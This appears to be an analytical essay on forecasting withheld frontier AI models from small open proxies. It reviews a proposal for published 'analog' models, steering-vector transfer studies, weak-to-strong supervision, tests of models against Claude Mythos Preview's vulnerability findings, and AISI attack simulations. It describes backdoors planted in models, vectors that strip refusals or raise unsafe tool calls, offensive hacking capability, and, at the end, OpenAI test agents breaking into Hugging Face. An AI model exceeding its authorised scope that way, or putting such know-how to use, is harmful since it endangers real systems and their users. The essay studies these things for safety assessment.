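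A forecast for a new generation of models has to allow for changes in data and training as well as size. Deniz and colleagues found that unsafe answers rose from 14.5% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 20.0% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. At OpenAI, they fell from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 3.1% for GPT-5. No trend based on size would have predicted both changes. König and colleagues describe a related problem with comparing models released at different times. Newer families reach the same benchmark scores with much less computing power, but developers have also tuned their training data more and more closely to the benchmarks. Published results alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from this tuning and how much from better architecture.

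Differences between developers can be larger than differences between sizes. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model gave 0.9% unsafe answers, compared with 20.0% for Gemma 4 at nearly the same size. That gap is more than twice the gap between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Even where every family follows the same kind of scaling law, the slope differs. In Wu and Wei's tests on true and false statements, doubling the size multiplied the probe error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. If a model with 8 billion parameters has an error of 0.10, the predicted error at 64 billion is 0.044 with the Qwen3.5 slope and 0.080 with the Ministral-3 slope.

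A relation fitted on one training recipe can sometimes hold for another. Koh and colleagues applied the curve linking their small model's score to a larger model's results to models trained on another dataset, and it gave accurate predictions for a 7-billion-parameter model. But they tried only one other dataset, because training the two additional models took thousands of hours on specialised chips. They also controlled both recipes, whereas an outsider usually doesn't know how a withheld model's recipe differs from the small models'.

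Outsiders may not know the size of the withheld model. König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep it secret, and without it nobody can place the model on the trend line. Some models also have two sizes, because they use only part of their weights for each word. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time. The trend for its family predicts a probe error of 0.028 from the larger number and 0.089 from the smaller, and Wu and Wei measured 0.044. If a withheld model's developer discloses neither number, an outsider can offer only a range of forecasts, one for each plausible size.

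## The proposal that laboratories publish small "analog" models

Outsiders could make better forecasts about a withheld model if its developer published a small model trained in the same way. In *Position* (October 2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the company Martian propose that the law require this. Every laboratory that releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, would also have to publish a small "analog" model that anyone could download, study and modify.

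### What a developer would have to publish

The analog would need between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the frontier model, the same or a closely matching architecture, and identical training data and objectives. The developer would have to finish training it by distillation from the frontier model. One to three months after deploying the frontier model, the developer would publish the analog's weights, a general description of the data, and scripts or documents that let others reproduce the training. Regulators could fine developers that didn't comply, or suspend their future releases.

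Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In ordinary pre-training, a model sees only which word came next in a text. In distillation, the small model also sees the probability qᵢ that the large model gave to each possible next word i, and adjusts its own probabilities pᵢ to minimise

−Σ qᵢ · ln pᵢ,

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the large model gives 90% to "Canberra" and 8% to "Sydney", the small model learns the answer and also learns which mistake is likeliest. Developers can also simply train the small model on the large one's written answers. Either way, the small model copies only what the large one does on the chosen texts. If the large model misbehaves after a rare trigger that these texts don't contain, distillation won't pass the behaviour on.

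The public would already be using the frontier model when the analog came out, so the analog couldn't inform the decision to release the frontier model. By contrast, OpenAI published the small versions of GPT-2 first. The rule also doesn't seem to cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Upadhyay and colleagues' argument has three steps:

1. Models of different sizes develop similar internal representations.
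2. A safety measure found in a small model therefore also works in a large one.
3. Public research on the analog will therefore make the frontier model safer.

### How similar the representations are

For the claim about representations, Upadhyay and colleagues cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that models converge on a shared representation as they grow. They also cite *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025), which compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens and checked whether pairs close to each other in one model were also close in another.

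Token embeddings mostly agreed between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, even for the Llama model with 70 billion weights. The proposal leaves out two exceptions. Agreement within the Gemma 2 family was low. Some Llama 3 models, including those with 8 and 70 billion weights, use separate embeddings for reading and predicting tokens, and only the embeddings for predicting agreed well with those of other models.

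Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested the part of a model's calculation between the embeddings at its beginning and end. They ran roughly the first three quarters of Gemma 2 2B, converted its activations with a fitted matrix, and let Gemma 2 9B finish the calculation. Their figures correspond to a perplexity of 26.6 for the combination, 12.4 for the 2B model alone and 10.6 for the 9B model alone. The combination did far better than chance, so the two models have much in common. But it predicted text worse than the 2B model alone. With two sizes of GPT-2, the combination did about as well as the smaller model.

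### Moving a steering vector to a larger model

Most of the evidence that safety measures carry over concerns steering vectors. To make one, researchers average a model's activations on examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average on examples that don't:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely. A larger model has longer lists of activations, so researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix A such that

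A · (small model's activations) ≈ (large model's activations).

They then add A · v to the large model.

Suppose the small model has two activations, the large one has three, and the matrix A turns (a, b) into (a, b, a + b). The vector (1, −1) becomes (1, −1, 0), but no vector from the small model can become (0, 0, 1), because the third number is always the sum of the first two. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so a matrix from the smaller to the larger reaches at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions. If the large model represents a behaviour only in the remaining dimensions, no vector mapped from the small model can steer that behaviour.

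The proposal relies heavily on a 2025 study by Narmeen Oozeer and others. Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the researchers planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and found a vector that suppressed it. They moved the vector to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. In both, the share of triggers that worked fell from nearly 100% to less than 5%.

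Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, point out that Oozeer's team fitted its conversion on the same data it had used to derive the vectors, which makes success easier. Oozeer's team also mainly used a small neural network for the conversion, and had mixed or negative results with the simpler matrix method.

Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. They measured how much more likely the larger model became to choose multiple-choice answers that showed the behaviour. In most cases, the effect followed a similar trend to that of a vector made in the larger model. They didn't steer the 70-billion-weight model.

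Bello and colleagues used a vector from Gemma 2 2B to stop Gemma 2 9B from refusing harmful requests, and it worked about as well as a vector from the 9B model itself. Lee and colleagues had found low agreement between the embeddings of Gemma 2 models, so similar embeddings don't seem to be necessary for a vector to transfer. Chen and colleagues tried to change the language of replies using the same two models, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

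The most demanding test is by Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They studied tool calls, in which a model uses a program to perform a task. In one scenario, a user wants to exclude job applicants who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. The 14-billion-weight Ministral model refused, but after the researchers added a vector from its 8-billion-weight relative, it proposed a filter to exclude those applicants.

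Subtracting such a vector should make a model safer. A vector from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the rate of unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 70B by 35 percentage points, and the Ministral vector lowered it by 8 points in the 14-billion-weight model. Performance on ordinary tool tasks changed little, and random vectors had almost no effect on safety.

The Llama result warrants caution. Language models judged which calls were unsafe, without any human check, and the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. When the researchers tried to make Llama 70B less safe, a vector calculated from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, while the proper transferred vector raised them by only 27.5. The labels may therefore matter less than the method assumes. Transferred vectors also did not consistently outperform vectors made in the large model.

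| Study | Small model (weights) | Large model (weights) | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 1.5 and 3 billion | 3 and 6 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | 8 billion | 8 and 2.7 |
| Bello and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | 2 billion | 9 billion | 4.5 |
| Bonás and colleagues, Llama | 8 billion | 70 billion | 8.75 |
| The proposal | 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model | Frontier model | 20 to 200 |

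None of these experiments covered even the smallest size gap the proposal allows, a factor of 20. Under the proposal, an 8-billion-weight analog would stand for a frontier model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion weights. Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a 100-million-weight model could be used to steer one with 70 billion. Steering is unreliable even within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

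### A small supervisor for GPT-4

Upadhyay and colleagues also cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study in which a small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A much stronger model then trained on those labels. The researchers wanted to know whether the stronger model would do better than the small one supervising it, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

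According to the proposal, GPT-4 trained on labels from the 124-million-weight GPT-2 recovered over 90% of its own performance on three benchmarks: MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. This doesn't match the original paper. Burns and colleagues used small relatives of GPT-4 and state that GPT-2 was not among them, although they describe the weakest as "GPT-2-level". Their 22 language datasets include none of the three benchmarks. They also measured a share of the gap between the two models:

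share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor).

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language datasets, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for trusting its own confident predictions. Models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train their assistants.

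The share of the gap recovered is a stricter measure than the share of total performance. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 84%, and the same student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap. Its score is 93% of what it would get with correct answers, but the supervisor's score is 67% of that same figure.

Burns and colleagues studied models spanning seven orders of magnitude in training computation, a much wider range than in the steering studies. But they call their methods proofs of concept that nobody should rely on yet. Their results are also weak evidence for examining a small model in place of a large one, because the experiment succeeded to the extent that the large model behaved differently from the small one that supervised it. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes.

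### What identical training data would cost

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. The largest item is 5,700 GPU-hours for training it from scratch. They don't name the chip, but their price of $12.29 an hour points to a high-end one such as Nvidia's H100. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the H100's peak. The total is then

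5,700 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations.

By the standard estimate, training takes about 6 operations per weight for every token, so the number of tokens is

8.2 × 10²¹ / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 170 billion.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a frontier model had used that much data, the analog would be trained on about 1% of it. Training the analog on all 15 trillion tokens would take 500,000 GPU-hours and cost about $6.1 million at the same price.

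The estimate is too low whichever chip is used. With the same data, training computation is proportional to the number of weights used for each token. If both models use all their weights, an analog 0.5% to 5% the size of the frontier model needs 0.5% to 5% of its training computation, which is 5 to 50 times the share that Upadhyay and colleagues estimate. They acknowledge this relationship but answer that the analog can share the frontier model's data preparation and training pipelines. That would save staff time and other expenses, but not GPU-hours, which account for almost all of their estimate.

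They also allow 1,000 GPU-hours for distillation. Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, so for a frontier model with 160 billion weights, those hours would cover only about 4 billion tokens. Running the large model would use most of the computation.

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could still afford a proper analog. A cheaper one trained on 1% of the data would be a problem for auditors, because its training would have left out most of the documents that might have taught the large model something dangerous.

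### Building a tool and certifying a model

Upadhyay and colleagues want researchers to develop safety tools on the analog and the public to use it to verify the safety of the frontier model, but these purposes need very different evidence.

A tool developed on the analog may not work on the large model, but this does little harm if somebody tests it there before relying on it. The steering experiments support using analogs this way, at least for models up to nine times larger. So does another result from Chen and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on a Pythia model with 70 million weights and used it as the starting point for one on a model with 160 million. At high levels of accuracy, this took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. Researchers used the same approach earlier when they developed attacks on open models and then applied them to GPT-4 and Claude 2.

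But only the developer can take the last step of transferring steering vectors to the large model. Bonás and colleagues needed the large model's activations to fit their conversion, and its responses to choose the steering strength. The proposal's release requirements don't oblige a developer to try what outsiders find or to report whether it worked. A developer with full access can also make vectors directly in the large model. The analog would mainly give it the ideas and labour of many more researchers.

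Certifying the frontier model by examining the analog is much harder to justify. Nobody tests the large model, so nobody would notice if the result failed to carry over. The large model may have abilities that the analog lacks, and behaviour can change with size in either direction, as the Gemma 3 models' unsafe answers did. None of the transfer experiments measured how often a clean result on a small model correctly predicted a clean result on a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues call the research on transfer "nascent" and concede that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models. They sensibly recommend continued testing and regular reviews of the policy, but the tests would need access to the frontier model.

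An analog could provide good evidence about the withheld model's training data. If the analog reproduces a private document that nobody could find elsewhere, the document was probably in the data that the two models share. The auditor would have to trust the developer's claim that the data were identical, because the proposal requires only a general description of them, though it suggests that national AI safety institutes could audit the developers' compliance reports.

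### Gemma, gpt-oss and Llama

Some developers of closed models already publish smaller open ones. Google describes Gemma as built from the same research and technology as its closed Gemini models. OpenAI published two open models called gpt-oss in August 2025 and said it had drawn on techniques from its internal models. Neither description establishes that the open and closed models share the same training data. The companies keep the sizes of their closed flagships secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the open models are between 0.5% and 5% of the size of the flagships.

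Even for the Gemma models, Lee and colleagues had no information about the training data and had to assume that the different sizes shared most of it. The steering studies that used Gemma moved vectors from one Gemma model to another, never to Gemini, whose activations outsiders can't see. Burns and colleagues used small relatives of a closed model, but they worked at OpenAI and had access to both.

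Outsiders could at least put the same questions to Gemma and Gemini and measure how well one model's answers predict the other's. Deniz and colleagues' figures for Gemma can't be combined with Keough's for Gemini to do this, because the first measure unsafe answers and the second measure sycophancy.

Upadhyay and colleagues present Meta's Llama as a natural experiment for their policy. They count more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used Llama models or their derivatives, and over 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version. This is good evidence that researchers will use open weights, but Llama was not a small copy of a withheld model. They say several of the safety methods later transferred to closed frontier models, but give no measurements.

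### Misuse and trade secrets

Anyone could download an analog, including people who want to misuse it or use it to practise attacks on the larger model. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that the analog would be much less capable, that the developer would have to test it for these risks before publication, and that regulators could limit its size or require output filters. The analog's lower capability is their best answer. Output filters are a weak safeguard because anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

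The analogs' limited capability is harder to reconcile with another part of their argument. They argue that small models make good stand-ins because distillation and similar techniques can compress models with trillions of weights while losing less than 2% of their capability. An analog that good would be dangerous if the original was, and customers might well use it instead of paying for the original. If the analog is much weaker, as seems likely at 0.5% of the size, it is safer to publish, but an auditor can learn less from it about what the original can do.

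Better transfer also helps attackers. Adding a transferred vector instead of subtracting it makes unsafe calls more frequent, by 76 points when Bonás and colleagues tried it on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. An attacker can't add vectors to a model that runs on the developer's servers, but can send it text. An analog with the same data and training might be more useful for developing harmful prompts than an unrelated open model. It would also help auditors find prompts that expose a flaw.

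Companies may also object that the analog would reveal their data and methods. Upadhyay and colleagues answer that developers could keep their infrastructure, optimisers and detailed data secret. The tenfold range of permitted sizes would also hide the frontier model's exact size. But under the proposal, developers would provide enough documentation to reproduce the analog's training, and reproducing it is difficult without the detailed data. The weights would also reveal the analog's architecture, which has to match the frontier model's closely, and perhaps some memorised text.

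The proposal compares the policy to American drug law, under which companies disclose formulas and trial results so that others can make generic versions once the patent expires. A generic manufacturer must show that its product delivers the same active ingredient to the body, in the same amount and at the same rate. The proposal includes no comparable test of whether an analog behaves like its frontier model.

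## Claude Mythos Preview: small open models on its published examples

Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers because it considered the model dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody outside Anthropic had an analog of the model. But the company did publish details of a few flaws the model had found, and the security company AISLE gave the faulty code to small open models to see whether they would notice the same flaws.

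### What Anthropic published

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits.

The researchers ran many copies of the model on a program's source code. Each copy focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. The researchers gave the copies little instruction beyond a request to find a vulnerability. The model could run the program to test its guesses, and another copy then reviewed each report. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The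 model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an attacker full control of a server.

Since nobody had reported these flaws before, the model could not have memorised them. But outsiders could check very few of the findings. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and developers had repaired fewer than 1% of them, so it kept the rest secret. It published hashes of its reports on some of the secret ones. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash from April, but the hashes don't show how many of the flaws are real. Outside experts had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sent them its most severe findings first, so the other reports may be less reliable.

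Some people suspected other motives for the limited release. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

### What AISLE tested

AISLE sells its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, so it gains if customers believe they can do without Mythos Preview. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, extracted the faulty function from the FreeBSD code, explained where its data came from, and asked eight models to assess it for vulnerabilities. Each model got a single request and no tools. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight found the flaw, which was that the function copied data from the network without checking that it would fit in the space reserved for it. Most of the models were open, and the smallest used only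 3.6 billion weights per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because several small faults have to combine to cause a problem. One of them involves numbers that wrap around when they get too large, which the models were prompted to consider. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered the full reasoning, and it proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD function well, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

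Fort concludes that skill at security work is "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. He also gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't, and several small models did better than much larger ones, which he describes as close to inverse scaling. One puzzle is weak evidence for such a trend, especially as he first ran the test in May 2025 and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 passes it. It is also hard to tell how much of the ranking on the OpenBSD flaw is luck, because each model answered only once.

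### The repaired function

After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test. On April 9 he added results for both versions of the function, with three runs per model. Six models completed all the runs:

| Model | Flawed function: correct answers | Repaired function: correct answers |
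|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two measures describe such a result. Sensitivity is the share of flawed cases that a test reports as flawed, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it reports as sound. For the six models together,

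sensitivity = 18/18 = 100%

specificity = 6/18 ≈ 33%.

GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 answered "vulnerable" for both the flawed function and the repaired one, giving them a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. A user could not have learned from their verdicts whether the flaw was present. They explained the real flaw correctly, but they also invented reasons why the repaired function was unsafe.

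Low specificity causes the same problem in a large program as it did for detectors of GPT-2's text, because most of the code is sound. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a model with the rates above would raise 6,660 false alarms, and only one alarm in 667 would point to a real flaw.

The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on real code than in this test, which used a newly repaired function that closely resembles a flawed one. But the figures come from that single function, so they are weak evidence about specificity in general. Even GPT-OSS-120b, which made no errors, gave only three answers, and that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 63% on this function.

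Fort argues that these errors show why a model needs a larger system around it to check its findings. That is reasonable, but the need for checking also makes the eight-out-of-eight result much weaker evidence than it first appears.

### Recognising a flaw and finding it

The debate about AISLE's study mixed up three claims:

- Small models can recognise a flaw in code that someone has picked out for them.
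- Small models can find that flaw in a whole codebase.
- Mythos Preview adds little to what other models can do.

AISLE's first study tested only recognition, as Fort acknowledges. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

Semgrep, a company that makes tools for scanning code, took away the hints. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models received the whole file containing each flaw, with a simple instruction to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models, and Semgrep ran each of the five eight times. The table shows how often they named the right function:

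| Model | FreeBSD: main finding | FreeBSD: mentioned at all | OpenBSD: main finding | OpenBSD: mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

No model gave a complete account of either flaw in these 80 runs. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. All three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each recovered the full reasoning once in eight runs. Semgrep scored answers partly by looking for key terms, and one DeepSeek answer got full marks although it concluded that the code was safe.

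These results are good evidence that finding a flaw is harder than recognising it. Semgrep goes further, saying that models reliably find a flaw when given a precise description of how it works, and that AISLE gave its models such a description. But AISLE's FreeBSD prompt gave background, not a description of the flaw, and seven of its eight models failed to recover the full OpenBSD reasoning even with a hint.

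The failures in Semgrep's tests don't prove that these models can't find the flaws. Eight misses in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% per run, and at that rate at least one of a few dozen runs would almost certainly succeed. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD but hasn't said how many of those runs covered the faulty file, so nobody outside the company can compare the models' success rates per attempt.

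The test setup mattered here too. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a test in which a coding agent reviewed the code in chunks. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Opus had missed the flaw in all eight runs of Semgrep's test, which used the whole file. If Opus's true success rate had been the same in both tests, the chance that all three successes in the eleven runs would fall in Vidoc's three would be 1 in 165. Dividing up the code, or some other feature of Vidoc's procedure, probably made the task easier.

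### AISLE's whole-codebase scan

Fort replies to the critics that a good scanning system can narrow down the code without human help. To test this, AISLE built a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, in which a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings several times to remove mistakes. Fort's *System Over Model* reports how six models did with this scanner on the complete FreeBSD file, before and after the repair.

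The scanner reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the old file (a sensitivity of 72%) and did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired one (a specificity of 94%). For the three models that had also taken part in the earlier control, correct answers fell from nine out of nine to six on flawed code and rose from five out of nine to eight on repaired code. This is the usual trade-off of a stricter review, which removes false alarms but also discards some real flaws. The specificity measure is also lenient, because Fort counted only reports of this particular flaw and ignored any other false alarms in the repaired file.

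AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series. The scan covered about 35,000 files and left hundreds of findings after the automated review. With help from other AI tools, Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one as a real bug, and the security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory flaw. Model fees for all the experiments came to less than $100.

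This is much better evidence for AISLE's position than the first study. It shows that a cheap model can find previously unknown bugs in a large codebase if somebody checks the best candidates. But AISLE designed the scanner's prompts for memory errors, the same general kind of flaw as the FreeBSD one, which was already public. Fort doesn't claim to have found the subtler OpenBSD flaw again, although AISLE scanned that system too. He also expects the scanner would miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full commercial system found.

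### Does Mythos Preview add anything?

None of these tests compared Mythos Preview directly with other models on the same task and budget. Most used flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which gives it a perfect score by definition and leaves out anything it missed. *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026), a programmer's benchmark of nine such flaws, also has a bias in the other direction. It includes only flaws that Claude Opus could understand when pointed to them, so it would exclude any that only Mythos Preview could understand.

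Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities separately. The evidence of an advance is much stronger for exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 security benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). In Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. AISLE's study can't contradict this, because Fort only asked models to describe in writing how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and never had them build or run anything.

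It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for its partners, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain may be fewer false alarms, which would mean less work for the people who check the reports.

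### Direct tests on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Mythos Preview directly. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must take it over completely. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts.

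AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

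Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Model on "The Last Ones" | Completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

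The number of completions alone doesn't show that the newer checkpoint was better. With nine successes in 20 attempts between them, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, and Epoch AI also describes that checkpoint as much stronger. The six-success gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint is much clearer, since it would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

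Anthropic's partners were already using the stronger version. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic gave them the later checkpoint on April 7, while some evaluators had tested an early internal one. Anyone who relied on AISI's April report would have underestimated the model in use, and might have thought that "Cooling Tower" was beyond it. AISI warned in May that later versions of the same model can change such estimates considerably. An outsider who used the publicly available Opus 4.6 as a proxy would have underestimated the model even more, because Opus 4.6 never completed the attack. The average number of steps completed would have been a better warning than the number of full attacks completed, since a model that gets halfway through an attack may need only a modest improvement to finish it.

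### How far behind are open models?

Withholding a model gives defenders time only until someone releases an open model of similar ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay by matching each open model to a closed model with similar results and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open model AISI tested. It performed about as well on short security tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

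AISLE found that a small open model could explain the OpenBSD flaw when given the right function. But two months later, the leading open model still could not complete a long attack as well as Opus 4.6, let alone Mythos Preview.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether future open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All the closed models in the comparison came from before those jumps, and a pattern in past models may not hold for the next one. AISI also said that the lag applied only to security tasks, and that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

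Another open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed almost immediately in July. A joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. According to Forkast, it averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones" and completed the attack once in 10 attempts. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, but its single completion is statistically compatible with the success rate of the Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI had reported on three months earlier. The same 10 attempts could therefore suggest a lag of either five months or three.

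### What later models settled

More people gained access to models of this strength during 2026, which resolved some of the disagreement. AISI has seen general-purpose models from several developers carry out long attacks unaided, so the evidence that this is possible no longer comes only from Anthropic. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attack simulations from the testing company Irregular, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% at the end of 2025. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. Kimi K3 has begun to solve some of these tasks, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the best closed models are still clearly more reliable over long operations.

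It is still unclear whether Mythos is better at finding flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* finally includes Mythos itself, through a scanning product called Claude Security. It tests for one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records. Mythos came 15th out of 17 on recall (sensitivity). An open model did better on both recall and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. However, a language model judged Mythos's answers, while Semgrep scored the others by fixed rules. Claude Security was also looking for many other types of flaw at the same time. The result is evidence against Mythos being best at everything, but it doesn't show how Mythos would do on subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD.

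AISI built a harder simulation with better defences, though still without human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Testing the previous model would again have given a false sense of security. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

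Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assumed that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to six months, and predicted that they would probably match GPT-6 Astra's abilities during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so a comparable open model would arrive between January and March 2027 if that lag held. The centre was sensible to allow the whole year, because AISI had warned in July that past lags may not predict how quickly open models catch up after a large jump.

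## The Hugging Face investigation: outsiders who could not query the model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Three outsiders investigated the attack. They had to work from records of what the models had done, whereas AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra by giving them attacks to carry out.

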